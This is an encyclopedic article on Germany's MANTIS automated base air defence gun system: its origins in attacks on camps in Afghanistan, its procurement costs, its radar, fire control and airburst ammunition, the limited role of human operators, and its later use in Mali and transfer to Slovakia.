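# MANTIS, the Bundeswehr's automated base air defence system

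## Attacks on German camps and the order for MANTIS, 2007–2009

MANTIS is a stationary air defence gun system that the German company Rheinmetall built for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. It protects a military camp by shooting down rockets, artillery shells, mortar bombs and drones in the last seconds before they land. Each system has six automatic 35 mm guns, two sensor units and a control centre. The name stands for Modular, Automatic and Network-capable Targeting and Interception System. The Bundeswehr first called it NBS C-RAM. NBS is short for *Nächstbereichschutzsystem* ("very short-range protection system"), and C-RAM stands for "counter rocket, artillery and mortar", the military term for detecting incoming projectiles, warning the people below and shooting the projectiles down. Germany bought two systems and gave both to Slovakia in 2023. Once an operator switches it on,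 MANTIS reportedly engages targets automatically, which has made it a common example in the international debate over autonomous weapons.

### Rockets and mortars in northern Afghanistan

The Bundeswehr wanted the system for Afghanistan. German troops in the north, part of the NATO-led force ISAF, lived in three camps, at Mazar-i-Sharif, Kunduz and Feizabad. Drawing on a research visit in August 2007, Lange (2008) reported in *Die Bundeswehr in Afghanistan*, a study for the Berlin institute Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, that rocket and mortar attacks on the camps were increasing, along with suicide bombings and ambushes. American diplomats also noted a significant rise in insurgent activity around Kunduz in 2007, in a cable that Scoop published as *New German Reinforcements Help PRT Kunduz Regain the Initiative*.

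The number of attacks is harder to establish. In 2013 members of the Left party asked the government how often rockets had hit Camp Marmal, the large German base near Mazar-i-Sharif, since September 2008. The published reply, Deutscher Bundestag's *Diskrepanz zwischen Unterrichtung des Parlaments und Vorfällen in Afghanistan* (2013), contains no figures, because the defence ministry classified its answer and deposited it in parliament's secure reading room.

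The questioners were particularly interested in 27 September 2008. Around midday that day, Daniel Lücking, an officer at Camp Marmal, heard two heavy explosions. The alarm sounded about a quarter of an hour later and lasted until the next morning. A colleague on the staff told Lücking that eight rockets had landed in the camp and that some had failed to explode. That number is second-hand, and because the reply to the questioners is classified, it does not publicly confirm or deny it. But Lücking heard the late alarm himself, which suggests that, at least on that day, the camp could not warn its people before the first impact.

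Up to March 2008, these attacks had caused no casualties inside the German camps. Lange put this down largely to luck, since either nobody was standing where the projectile landed or the warhead did not explode. He expected casualties if protection stayed as it was.

That protection was mostly passive. Soldiers slept and worked in containers and modular buildings, many with several layers of sandbags on the roof against direct mortar hits. Inside the perimeter stood fragment walls made of wire baskets filled with earth or gravel, which soldiers call HESCOs after the main manufacturer. Their number varied considerably from camp to camp. Rockets, however, arrive on a flat path and strike the side of a building, and Lange judged that even their fragments would probably go through the thin side walls. More HESCOs for all three camps would have cost less than ten million euros, by his estimate,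 and could have been put up quickly.

German soldiers did not always have bunkers either. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces' annual report for 2008 describes a large base under NATO responsibility where a rocket had landed close to the German quarters. Soldiers there had repeatedly asked for a bunker like the ones other nations' troops had, but nothing happened until the Commissioner took the matter to the defence committee and the minister.

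The Bundeswehr could attack a mortar position only after a delay and by sending soldiers out of the camp at some risk, and patrols around the perimeter were only a limited deterrent. Germany had a radar, COBRA, that could locate a mortar by tracking its bombs in flight, but did not send it to Afghanistan. According to Lange, this was because COBRA was bulky, had no link to the command systems and could not cover all directions at once, whereas fire on a camp could come from anywhere.

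### Why a mortar bomb is harder to stop than an aircraft

An air defence gun built to hit aircraft does not automatically work against mortar bombs, first because they are much smaller. The German government put the radar cross-section of a mortar bomb, a measure of how much of a radar's signal it reflects, at about 0.01 square metres. At the same distance, the bomb returns a hundredth of the echo of an aircraft with a cross-section of one square metre. Because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, the same radar can detect the bomb at roughly a third of the distance at which it can detect the aircraft.

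The defenders also have little time. "Very short range" in German planning meant a zone about three kilometres deep. A bomb falling at, say, 200 metres per second crosses that zone in fifteen seconds, during which the defenders have to detect it, work out its path, aim and fire, and the shells have to reach it. The bomb is also hard to stop. An aircraft will usually crash or turn away if its engine, fuel tank or pilot is hit. A mortar bomb has none of these. It is a thick steel case around an explosive charge, already falling, and a few punctures will not stop it. The defender has to set off the charge, break the case open or at least knock the bomb off course.

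In 2006 and 2007 the Bundeswehr studied whether the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank with two 35 mm guns, could guard the camps as a stopgap, with help from an external radar. Deutscher Bundestag's *Konzept der Bundesregierung zur Flugabwehr und Luftverteidigung* (2009), the government's written answer to the opposition Free Democrats, describes the outcome. To hit such small targets often enough, the Gepard would have needed AHEAD ammunition (shells that release a cloud of tungsten pellets just in front of the target), a new device to measure each shell's speed as it left the barrel, heavily revised fire-control software, faster computers, and an external control centre to operate the tanks remotely. The tanks were already more than thirty years old, and the government concluded that the work would take too long and cost too much.

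### From Skyshield to NBS C-RAM

Skyshield, a transportable air defence system, already had most of what the Gepard lacked. The Swiss firm Oerlikon Contraves, by then a Rheinmetall subsidiary and later renamed Rheinmetall Air Defence, had designed it to defend against aircraft, missiles and drones. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2008) described a unit as two 35 mm guns, each with 228 rounds, and a radar. Skyshield fired AHEAD ammunition from the start, and its crew controlled the guns from a separate command post.

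Even so, the conversion changed nearly every part of the system. Rheinmetall's announcement of the development contract, carried by DefenceTalk as *Rheinmetall Air Defence System to Protect Bundeswehr Forward Operating Bases from Attack*, listed the guns, sensors, fire-control technology and ammunition as things to modify and improve. The ammunition mattered most against the thick steel cases of mortar bombs. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Germany Orders MANTIS C-RAM Base Defense Systems*, Oerlikon Contraves had to redesign the AHEAD round so that its pellets were heavy enough to destroy the bombs reliably. The layout also grew from two guns and one radar to six guns and two sensor units.

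The US Army, under mortar fire in Iraq, had taken the quicker route of adapting the Navy's Phalanx, a 20 mm ship's gun already in production, for use on land. The land version fires shells that self-destruct in the air so that misses do not fall on the surrounding area.

There is little evidence from firing trials before the German order. The Jerusalem Post's *Turkish army test of interest to Israel* (2008), whose headline names the wrong army, reported on 13 January that the German military would begin testing Skyshield in Turkey the following week against mortars and short-range rockets. Israel's defence ministry planned to follow the tests closely because it was looking for a defence against rockets fired from Gaza. People close to the project told the newspaper that the shells needed a stronger charge to deal with simple rockets. This is an odd requirement for a round that destroys its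 target by the impact of its pellets, but it is consistent with the broader point that the existing ammunition was too weak for the new task.

Army Technology, a trade website, instead dates a successful live firing in Turkey "in real-time operating conditions" to the summer of 2008, after twelve months of development. There may have been two rounds of firing, the first with the original Skyshield and the second with the modified version, or one of the dates may be wrong. Neither account gives the number of projectiles fired, the number hit or what counted as a hit, so the degree of success is unclear. By September 2008, StrategyPage was reporting that the system was ready for production and was expected in Afghanistan the next year.

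### The contracts and what they cost

The German procurement agency BWB signed the development contract with Rheinmetall in Koblenz on 30 March 2007. The first working unit was to be ready in the third quarter of 2009. The contract did not commit Germany to buy the system, and Rheinmetall described a purchase at the time only as a possibility.

That decision came in May 2009. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved the purchase of two systems, according to a parts supplier's notice, Army Technology's *Protection Systems in Afghanistan*. Defense Industry Daily gives the date as 13 May and the budget as €136 million. Rheinmetall announced the order six days later, in a release reproduced as Deagel's *Germany Purchases Two NBS Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar Weapon Systems* (2009).

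| Date | Item | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Development of NBS C-RAM | €48 million |
| May 2009 | Two complete systems | about €110.8 million |
| May 2009 | Option for documentation and training | about €20 million |
| May 2009 | Ammunition, under a follow-on contract | about €13.4 million |

The development money and the ammunition are separate contracts, not part of the price of the systems. It is unclear whether that price, €110.8 million, includes the €20 million option for training and documentation. Rheinmetall wrote that the contract "encompasses two systems as well as an option", which could mean that it does. Defense Industry Daily adds the option on top, for a total of €130.8 million, and this is the more natural reading, since a buyer pays for an option only on taking it up. Rheinmetall's headline figure of "over €120 million" fits either reading, because the systems and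 ammunition together come to €124.2 million. The budgeted €136 million matches none of these totals. If the option is extra, Germany committed about €172 million between 2007 and 2009, including development, and about €192 million if it also bought the training and documentation.

The officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post put the price of a standard two-gun Skyshield at $20 million. At that rate, six guns would have cost $60 million. One German system with six guns cost €55.4 million, or about $75 million at the exchange rate of the time. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from a sales pitch and the packages differed in more than the guns, but the German version does not seem far more expensive than the standard product.

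By the time of the order, Germany expected MANTIS to enter service in 2011, about two years later than planned in 2007.

Lange had pointed out in 2008 that two systems could not cover three camps, and that a single system would not protect the whole area of every camp. He wanted at least two more immediately, and eight to ten in all, to allow for training, other missions and further development. The government placed the order as the first step of *System Flugabwehr*, or SysFla, a plan to renew the army's air defences, with stationary, mobile and light components to follow. In the July 2009 Deutscher Bundestag paper, the government put procurement under SysFla at about €3.6 billion and said that Spain, Italy, France and others had declared that they intended to buy NBS C-RAM.

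The Bundeswehr had planned to buy two further systems but never did. Accounts of the programme do not explain why, but two later events probably contributed. The Bundeswehr did not deploy MANTIS to Afghanistan, although the mission there had justified the purchase. In August 2010 the defence minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, gave the air force responsibility for all air defence, taking it away from the service that had drawn up SysFla.

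### Rheinmetall's claim to a world first

Rheinmetall said in the May 2009 announcement that the Bundeswehr would be "the world's first army to possess an effective defence" against this kind of attack. It added that other countries' forces had also lacked a weapon that could intercept small incoming projectiles.

The American record contradicts this. Two months earlier Jim Bloodsworth, who headed testing in the US Army's C-RAM office, had described its history at a conference. In *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, Bloodsworth (2009) said that commanders in the field asked for a way to destroy mortar rounds in June 2004 and that the Army began fielding guns in April 2005. A land-based Phalanx made its first interception in combat in March 2006, a year before Germany signed even the development contract. Britain had also deployed land-based Phalanx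 guns. German observers knew about these guns. Lange wrote in 2008 that the Americans were protecting their camps successfully with Phalanx, and in its answer of July 2009 the German government called it the existing American system, which the United States now wanted to improve.

Rheinmetall could have defended the sentence only by relying on the word "effective". The American cover was certainly patchy. By March 2009 fifteen bases had the sensors and alarms, but only three had guns. How well the guns worked is less certain. StrategyPage wrote, without giving a source, that they stopped 70 to 80 percent of the rockets and mortar shells fired within their range. Bloodsworth, whose programme it was, gave no rate. But Rheinmetall had published no hit rate for its own system either, and in May 2009 the Bundeswehr was still about two years away from having that system in service.

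## How MANTIS detects, tracks and fires

Each MANTIS system that Rheinmetall delivered has nine main pieces: six guns, two sensor units, and an operations and fire control centre from which the crew runs the rest. According to *Waffensysteme und Großgerät*, an equipment booklet from the German defence ministry (BMVg), each gun is 5.5 metres long and weighs about 5.8 tonnes, and each sensor unit weighs about 3.5 tonnes. The control centre is a container that soldiers widen on site from 2.4 to 6.8 metres. It weighs 14.2 tonnes empty, which brings the total for all nine pieces to about 56 tonnes. Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*, a 2023 news report for the defence publisher Janes, also lists a maintenance console and a simulator for training operators. He puts the maximum at eight guns per system, though Germany bought six for each.

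A sensor unit has a search radar that scans the sky for new objects and a tracking radar that then follows one object by repeatedly measuring its position. Its identification device sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its television camera, infrared camera and laser rangefinder provide a second way to see the target and measure its distance. According to the ministry, the system works day and night in all weather, and the Bundeswehr can also set it up without guns, solely to warn a camp, which the ministry calls "Sense and Warn".

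The guns are revolver cannons, in which a rotating cylinder of chambers feeds a single barrel. Each can fire up to 1,000 rounds a minute. Rheinmetall's *Leadership in Ammunition Effectiveness*, a 2020 brochure, lists only one 35 mm cannon with that rate of fire, the KDG, whose barrel is a little over three metres long.

### Detection, track and warning

If insurgents fire a mortar at a camp from three kilometres away with the tube at 45 degrees, the bomb flies for √(2 × 3,000 / 9.81), or about 25 seconds, ignoring air resistance. On the same assumption, it leaves the tube at about 172 metres per second, climbs to 750 metres and lands at its launch speed.

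Fiorenza writes that the MANTIS radar can acquire a target within two seconds and gives 20 to 30 seconds' warning of an attack. In this example that is nearly the whole flight, so the radar has to detect the bomb soon after it leaves the tube. Army Technology writes that the radar recognises missiles "fired onto a base from about 3km". The two accounts agree if this means that the mortar stands three kilometres away, but conflict if it means that the radar can only detect a bomb within that distance, because a falling bomb covers it in about 15 seconds. Hills and buildings can also hide the first part of the flight, so 20 to 30 seconds is probably the warning under good conditions.

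Once a mortar bomb has left the tube, only gravity and air resistance act on it, so a computer can calculate its whole path from a few radar measurements, forwards to where it will land and backwards to the mortar. Small measurement errors grow over the flight. An error of one metre per second in the bomb's speed shifts the predicted impact point by about 20 metres after 20 seconds. The prediction improves as the radar collects more measurements. A rocket is harder to trace back to its launcher because its motor pushes it during the first part of the flight.

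According to Rheinmetall's 2009 announcement, as carried by Deagel, this calculation lets people in the predicted impact zone take cover and shows the Bundeswehr where the attackers fired from. Camp Marmal had neither capability during the attack of September 2008. Neither Rheinmetall's announcement nor Fiorenza's report gives the time MANTIS needs to turn a radar track into an alarm, although most of the protective value of a gunless system depends on it. Twenty seconds is enough to reach a nearby bunker, or at least to lie down behind a wall.

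### From the track to the first shot

The trade website Army Technology expects MANTIS to fire 4.5 seconds after detecting a target. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), a survey of 28 air defence systems, gives four to five seconds, citing another trade website. If acquisition takes two of the 4.5 seconds, about 2.5 seconds remain for the fire control computer to calculate an intercept point and assign a gun, and for the gun to turn and open fire.

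The computer has to aim the gun at the place where the bomb will be when the shell arrives. A 35 mm shell needs about 2.3 seconds to travel two kilometres, and in that time a bomb moving at 172 metres per second covers about 400 metres. This method works well against mortar bombs, which cannot change course, but less well against anything that can steer, and it becomes harder with distance. That may explain why Rheinmetall gives an effective range of up to 4,500 metres for the ammunition, while Watts and Bode list a maximum range of three kilometres for MANTIS as a whole.

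One gun normally takes each target. Fiorenza adds that two guns, each directed by its own radar, can engage several targets. Watts and Bode found no figure for how many targets MANTIS can track or engage at once, which matters in a salvo such as the eight rockets that reportedly hit Camp Marmal. Each sensor unit has one tracking radar, so the number of targets MANTIS can fire on precisely at any moment could be closer to two than to six, with the guns engaging the rest in turn. It is also unclear how the software ranks targets or chooses among the guns. With a computed impact point, it could save ammunition by not firing at a bomb headed for empty ground, but Rheinmetall does not state whether MANTIS does this.

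### How AHEAD ammunition works

An ordinary 35 mm shell would have to hit a mortar bomb directly, and the bomb is often less than ten centimetres wide. An AHEAD round instead opens just in front of the target and releases a cone of tungsten pellets, which Rheinmetall calls sub-projectiles, into its path. The round contains almost no explosive. A charge of less than one gram opens the casing, and the speed of the pellets causes the damage.

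Everything depends on opening the round at the right moment, and a simple clock in the fuze controls this. Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Ahead Air Burst Ammunition* and the 2020 brochure describe the sequence:

1. The fire control computer decides how far in front of the target the round should open and calculates the flight time to that point.
2. As the round passes through coils at the end of the barrel, they measure its exact speed.
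3. Electronics at the gun compare this speed with the expected one and correct the flight time.
4. Another coil transmits the corrected time to the fuze, which draws its electricity from the shock of firing and needs no battery.

At more than 1,000 metres per second, the round covers ten centimetres in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so measurement and correction must be almost instantaneous.

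The gun measures the muzzle velocity of every round because it varies slightly from one round to the next. Propellant temperature and barrel wear both affect it. If drag is ignored, a round travelling 10 metres per second faster than expected will be 10 metres too far along after one second and 20 metres too far after two. A fuze set for the expected speed will open the round too far along by the same distance.

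In Rheinmetall's example, a round leaves the muzzle at 1,043 metres per second and the fuze opens it 2.332 seconds later, at a distance of 2,000 metres. Without air resistance, it would get there in 1.92 seconds. Rheinmetall gives a standard muzzle velocity of 1,050 metres per second for a closely related 35 mm round. If the same standard applies here, the round in the example is seven metres per second slow, and the electronics have to add roughly 16 thousandths of a second to the fuze time. The round is travelling at roughly 700 metres per second by the end of its flight, so without that correction it would open about 11 metres short. The related round's fuze can be set in steps of two thousandths of a second, and at that distance the shell travels less than two metres in each step.

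A difference of a few metres in how far from the target a round opens greatly affects the target's chance of survival. Rheinmetall publishes the pellet spread of a standard AHEAD round that opens 1,000 metres from the gun. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation of how many pellets from a 36-round burst would hit an 82 mm mortar bomb, a common size, flying straight at the gun. The calculation assumes that the bomb is inside every cone, the pellets are evenly spread and all the rounds open at the same distance from the bomb.

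| Distance after opening | Pellet speed | Width of the cone | Pellets per square metre | Expected hits on the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 806 m/s | 1.8 m | 61 | about 12 |
| 20 m | 742 m/s | 3.5 m | 15 | about 3 |
| 30 m | 683 m/s | 5.3 m | 7 | about 1.3 |
| 40 m | 629 m/s | 7.1 m | 4 | about 0.8 |

At 40 metres, on these assumptions, the bomb has nearly an even chance of passing through the burst untouched. The pellets also lose about two fifths of their energy between 10 and 40 metres, which matters against a thick steel case. But opening the round as late as possible makes the cone so narrow that a small aiming error puts the bomb outside it. Rheinmetall describes the choice of distance as a balance between the probability of hitting the target and the probability of destroying it.

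### The burst and its result

Fiorenza reports bursts of up to 36 rounds. At 1,000 rounds a minute, a 36-round burst lasts about 2.2 seconds. Each round holds 152 pellets of 3.3 grams each, so the burst releases 5,472 pellets weighing about 18 kilograms in total. Army Technology gives a burst of 24 rounds, which would last 1.4 seconds and release 3,648 pellets weighing 12 kilograms. The two figures are compatible if the length of the burst varies with the target. Rheinmetall's 2020 brochure mentions such a feature for its airburst ammunition in general. The crew picks a target category, defined in advance by the customer, that determines the number of rounds and the density of the pellet cloud. MANTIS presumably makes this choice in software, since only seconds are available.

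It is less certain that the German C-RAM round contains 152 pellets of 3.3 grams, although trade publications regularly give these figures for MANTIS. Rheinmetall's current brochure lists 152 pellets for a general-purpose AHEAD round and mentions special C-RAM ammunition separately, without a pellet count. Oerlikon Contraves also reportedly developed heavier pellets for use against mortar bombs, and a round would carry fewer of them. The total of 18 kilograms should still be about right, because the basic 35 mm design carries 500 grams of tungsten whatever the pellet size.

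If each MANTIS gun carries 228 rounds, like those of the original Skyshield, it can fire six full bursts before soldiers have to reload it. The barrels also wear out. In the Bundeswehr's *New barrels for the new Mantis air defense system*, Heiko Meißner, a test manager at the weapons test centre in Meppen, describes firing barrels from a new production series until they broke. The tests used up three barrels and around 4,000 rounds, or about 1,300 rounds (37 full bursts) per barrel. Meißner said the barrels were lasting longer than expected.

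Rounds that miss self-destruct in flight. The related 35 mm round does so after 8.2 seconds, about five kilometres from the gun. This prevents whole shells from landing outside the camp, but their tungsten still falls to the ground.

After the burst, an operator or the system itself has to check whether the bomb is still coming. The tracking radar and the cameras could both show this, since a bomb that has exploded or broken up no longer follows the predicted path. Published descriptions of MANTIS do not explain how the system makes the check or whether it fires again automatically. There would often be time to check and fire again. If the radar first detects a bomb 15 seconds before impact and the gun opens fire 4.5 seconds later, the last pellets reach the bomb about seven seconds before it would land.

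### What the crew decides

The clearest human decision comes before any attack, when, according to Watts and Bode, operators in the control centre assess the air situation and decide whether to activate the system. Once active, it runs in automatic mode without further human involvement, though operators monitor it and can shut it down quickly if it picks the wrong target or the situation changes. Watts and Bode based this on a Bundeswehr web page and a report published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Fiorenza similarly writes that someone activates MANTIS manually from the command post, after which it is "fully automated", but a person can still overrule an engagement.

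Rheinmetall's 2009 announcement more weakly describes the guns and the fire control unit as "largely automated". The company's release on the 2012 handover, published by Army Technology as *Rheinmetall Transfers MANTIS Air Defence System to the German Air Force*, uses just "automated". These descriptions do not necessarily conflict. Fiorenza was describing what happens between activation and the end of an engagement, whereas Rheinmetall was describing the equipment, which people still have to set up, load, switch on and repair. That work is considerable, and Fiorenza reports in *Slovakia receives MANTIS C-RAM system from Germany* that Slovakia had more than 100 soldiers trained to operate and maintain its two systems.

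An operator can overrule the system but has little time to do so. If acquisition takes two seconds and the gun fires after 4.5, the operator has about 2.5 seconds to notice the target, recognise a mistake and react. Stopping the gun halfway through a burst would save the remaining rounds but could not recall those already in the air, whose fuzes are set. *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme* (Wegmann 2014), a working paper from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, likewise concludes that people can intervene before C-RAM guns fire, but that the short time available makes the effect very limited. It quotes the defence analyst Peter W. Singer, who put the time for overriding such a machine at half a second. Against mortar bombs, then, an operator has a much better chance of preventing a wrong engagement by switching off automatic fire beforehand than by stopping a particular burst.

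The guns may also have a slower mode of operation. JAPCC's *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, a study by a NATO-accredited centre for air power, notes that Skyshield can fire automatically within seconds of detection if the crew has activated that mode, which implies that Skyshield has at least one other mode. The ministry's booklet and Rheinmetall's releases do not state whether MANTIS kept it, whether a German crew could require a person to release each burst, who sets the zones into which the guns may fire, or who may order automatic fire. Somebody has to settle these questions at any camp with its own airfield. Watts and Bode warn that the rules under which soldiers use such systems are uncertain, and that public information about the systems' automatic functions is sometimes vague or contradictory.

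### Manned aircraft

The 2012 release lists both manned and unmanned aircraft among the threats that MANTIS can engage. According to Altair's *MANTIS w Luftwaffe* (2012), a Polish trade report on the handover, the system works automatically, like most modern air defence systems, but operators supervise it because it might accidentally shoot down a civil aircraft.

The equipment would allow a crew to treat aircraft differently from mortar bombs. Mortar bombs are small and, unlike aircraft, follow a ballistic path, so radar data should usually be enough to tell them apart. The identification device can recognise friendly aircraft that answer correctly, but an aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken or switched off. The crew also has more time to assess an aircraft. A drone flying at 40 metres per second needs 75 seconds to cross three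 kilometres, long enough for someone to look at it through the cameras and decide whether to fire. It would be reasonable to reserve automatic fire for falling projectiles and require a human order for anything that might have a pilot. But neither Altair nor the German sources describe such a rule, and Altair's account is also compatible with a single automatic mode that an operator only watches.

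### Programmed rules or machine learning

Rheinmetall, the ministry, Fiorenza, and Watts and Bode do not mention machine learning in connection with MANTIS, and the functions they describe do not need it. Predicting a bomb's path, finding an intercept point and correcting a fuze time are calculations that engineers can write in advance from known physical laws. Wegmann says more explicitly that the guns respond to incoming targets that match certain parameters, and that C-RAM systems have a preprogrammed ability to react rather than an ability to make independent decisions.

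Target classification is the least documented part of the process. Software that separates mortar bombs from birds, drones and aircraft could use fixed limits on speed, size and path, or a statistical model trained on radar recordings. Wegmann says MANTIS can distinguish between different incoming objects but does not describe how. The paper's descriptions of individual systems come largely from manufacturers and military technology websites, and Wegmann could not check them against the systems' actual performance. MANTIS more likely uses fixed rules, given that Rheinmetall developed it from Skyshield between 2007 and 2009, but confirming this would require access to the software or its technical documentation.

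## Service in Germany, Mali and Slovakia, 2011–2026

### Delivery to the air force

Published dates for the arrival of MANTIS in the Bundeswehr range from 2011 to 2015, largely because they refer to different steps. According to some accounts, the air force took over the system on 1 January 2011, but this was probably a transfer of responsibility rather than a delivery. The army had planned MANTIS as part of its own air defences, but in August 2010 zu Guttenberg gave the whole task to the air force, and the start of the next year was a natural date for the change.

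The first equipment seems to have followed within months. StrategyPage wrote that the first unit was ready in 2011, and Meißner, the test manager at Meppen, said that the Bundeswehr procured MANTIS that year, although the order dates from 2009. Army Recognition's *Rheinmetall has delivery MANTIS air defence system to the German Air Force* (2012) describes the formal handover in 2012, when Rheinmetall board member Bodo Garbe presented the system to the air force at a ceremony in Husum, near the North Sea coast. This fits Fiorenza's account that the Bundeswehr received both systems at the end of 2012. Otten, Lucassen and colleagues from the right-wing AfD party give the latest date. In *Einsatzbereitschaft des Flugabwehrsystems MANTIS in Mali*, a set of questions they put to the government in 2020, they wrote that the Bundeswehr introduced its two systems over a period lasting until 2015. That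 period may include training and acceptance work after the hardware had arrived.

MANTIS went to a unit separate from the air force's missile wing in Husum. According to the Bundeswehr's *Ground-Based Air Defense*, this was 61 Surface-to-Air Missile Group in Panker, near the Baltic, which also operated the Light Air Defence System (LeFlaSys), a family of small vehicles with short-range missiles. The group took MANTIS to Mautern in Austria for a large exercise. In a 2019 answer to members of parliament, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government listed two MANTIS systems and two LeFlaSys platoons as the Bundeswehr's means of protecting sites and its own troops from air attack.

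The Bundeswehr kept the guns in working order. The barrel tests at Meppen were a quality check before the air force received the new barrels. Meißner told the Bundeswehr that the test gun had fired more than 22,000 rounds. At about 1,300 rounds per barrel, that is enough to wear out some 17 barrels. The gun was firing into a mound of earth, so the tests measured wear but not whether it could hit a mortar bomb.

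### Why MANTIS did not go to Afghanistan

Rheinmetall knew before the Husum ceremony that MANTIS would not go to Afghanistan, the country Germany had ordered it for. "It will remain in Germany; it won't go to Afghanistan," Fabian Ochsner, a vice-president of Rheinmetall Air Defence, told journalists in Dresden on 19 July, according to Shephard Media's *Germany furthers C-RAM system*. He called the decision a missed chance for the company. The year was most likely 2011 or 2012, since he spoke a few weeks after a delivery to the air force and said that MANTIS had reached initial operational capability (the point at which a unit can first use a new weapon) earlier that year.

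The German government does not appear to have explained the decision publicly, but timing is a plausible reason. In November 2010 NATO agreed to hand security over to Afghan forces by the end of 2014, so a system that entered service in 2011 or 2012 would have been used there only briefly. This explains the decision better for Feizabad and Kunduz, which the Bundeswehr left in 2012 and 2013, than for Camp Marmal, where German troops stayed until 2021.

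In its text for the Husum ceremony, Rheinmetall still cited attacks on ISAF installations in Afghanistan as an example of what MANTIS could stop.

### Sensors without guns in Mali

The only foreign mission for MANTIS began in November 2017 in Mali, where German soldiers serving with the UN peacekeeping force MINUSMA lived in Camp Castor at Gao, in the north-east. In September 2017, StrategyPage reported that Islamist fighters had been firing rockets and mortar shells at the camp. According to a Jane's article reposted by MilitaryLeak (2017), the Bundeswehr had prepared for the deployment with a June exercise at the army's combat training centre in Letzlingen.

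The guns stayed in Germany. The air force told Jane's that it would send MANTIS in its "sense and warn" form because the threat from rockets, artillery and mortars was growing and the sensors would make soldiers safer.

Otten and colleagues objected that MANTIS protected the camp only indirectly as long as shells could reach it unhindered, and that the government was overstating matters when it told parliament that the system increased protection against such fire. They asked for the arguments for and against sending the guns, given that the government itself considered the security situation in Mali to have worsened again in 2019 and 2020. The objection is fair but incomplete, because an alarm does save lives if there is a bunker nearby, and at Camp Marmal in 2008 the alarm had come only after the first explosions.

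The Bundeswehr may have left the guns behind for practical reasons, though this is hard to confirm. Leaving out the six guns, which together weigh about 35 tonnes, cut the equipment's weight from about 56 tonnes to 21. Camp Castor was also beside Gao's airport, so automatic guns there would have fired into airspace used by UN aircraft. Tungsten from every burst would have fallen in or around an inhabited area.

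The sensors warned partner countries' troops and the neighbouring UN camp as well as the German contingent, and they ran continuously from the day the Bundeswehr switched them on. Otten and colleagues worried about the wear this caused. With only two systems, a broken radar in Gao might have to be replaced with one from the system in Germany, which would stop training there. They wanted the Bundeswehr to buy at least one more system. Lange had warned in 2008 of much the same shortage.

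It is unclear when MANTIS left Gao. It was still there in November 2020. From July 2022 the camp also had a Ground Alerter 10, a lighter warning radar from the French company Thales. According to the Bundeswehr's *Material kommt an* (2024), this radar scans in all directions, calculates a projectile's path and launch point, and raises the alarm only if the projectile will land in the protected area. Germany ordered the type in March 2021 under an urgent procedure and eventually bought 17. The Bundeswehr does not call it a replacement for MANTIS, but a single camp would hardly have needed both for long. The MANTIS sensors must have left by October 2023, when Slovakia received both MANTIS systems. The last German soldiers flew out of Gao on 12 December, according to the Bundesregierung's *Federal Armed Forces withdrawn from Mali*.

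There is also little evidence of how well the sensors worked. Despite their criticism, Otten and colleagues accepted press reports that MANTIS had proved itself in Mali, but they gave no figures for attacks detected, timely warnings or false alarms. Without such figures, the claim may mean only that the equipment kept running in the heat and dust.

### The gift to Slovakia

On 7 February 2023 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the head of the armed forces, General Eberhard Zorn, announced that Germany would give both systems to Slovakia. Slovakia borders Ukraine and had given Kyiv its only long-range air defence battery, a Soviet-designed S-300, the year before. The transfer was to be free and permanent, according to the Slovak Ministry of Defence's *Germany to provide Slovakia with MANTIS C-RAM Air Defence System for free* (2023).

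Jaroslav Naď, then the Slovak defence minister, valued the gift at €120 million, according to CZ Defence's *Slovakia receives two MANTIS systems from Germany* (2023). That is close to the 2009 contract price of €110.8 million, so it looks more like a purchase price than the value of equipment already more than ten years old. CZ Defence also noted that Slovakia's own air defences would remain insufficient.

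The package included training and a separate surveillance radar with a range of up to 100 kilometres, according to *Mantis Air defence systems in Slovakia*, a report by the Slovak public broadcaster STVR. The radar could help considerably against drones. A drone flying at 40 metres per second needs more than 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, although hills and the curve of the earth hide low-flying drones until they are much closer. The extra range is of no use against mortar bombs, which fly only a few kilometres.

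TurDef's *Germany Strengthens NATO's eastern flank with MANTIS* reported that Slovak soldiers trained at Todendorf, on Germany's Baltic coast. Officials from the two defence ministries signed the gift agreement on 8 June, when the new Slovak defence minister, Martin Sklenár, expected the first system within weeks, according to the Slovak Ministry of Defence's *Slovak and German Ministries of Defence sign gift agreement for MANTIS* (2023). Both systems were handed over on 24 October at a ceremony at the air force brigade in Nitra, where Sklenár said that they "are proof that our alliance pays off for Slovakia". Fiorenza reported that Slovakia had more than 100 trained soldiers by then and that the ministry intended MANTIS to protect critical infrastructure in the east of the country.

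A new government took office the next day, with Robert Kaliňák as defence minister. His announcements in November 2026 concerned other weapons. On 20 November Teraz.sk's *R. Kaliňák* (2026) reported that a second battery of Barak MX, an Israeli missile system, was on its way. Five days later Teraz.sk reported that Slovakia had been offered portable anti-aircraft missiles and was interested in SAN, a Polish air defence project aimed at military drones.

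Public sources do not establish whether the two MANTIS systems are operational in 2026, which sites they guard or whether they have fired at anything. Slovakia has good reason to keep the sites secret, because an attacker who knows the location of a gun with a range of three kilometres can fly around it. Kaliňák's interest in SAN does not show whether the systems are operational, because Slovakia would want more anti-drone weapons even if both worked perfectly. If each system covers a circle three kilometres in radius, the two together protect about 57 square kilometres, or about 0.1 percent of the country.

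### The combat record

MANTIS is not publicly known to have shot down a hostile target. The Bundeswehr never deployed the guns on an operation, so they cannot have shot one down in German service, and they are not known to have engaged one in Slovak service.

Public evidence from trials is poor. Accounts of the 2008 firings in Turkey give no hit rate, and the tests in Meppen were about barrels. The only kill probability in circulation comes from Großwald's *Germany Approves 35 mm C-RAM Layer to Counter Drone Swarms* (2025), an analysis by a defence news service. It assumes a 60 percent chance of a kill and about 40 rounds per kill, and attributes these figures to "historic MANTIS system data" without identifying the data. The second figure may just be the 24-round burst length reported by Army Technology divided by the assumed 60 percent success rate, which gives exactly 40.

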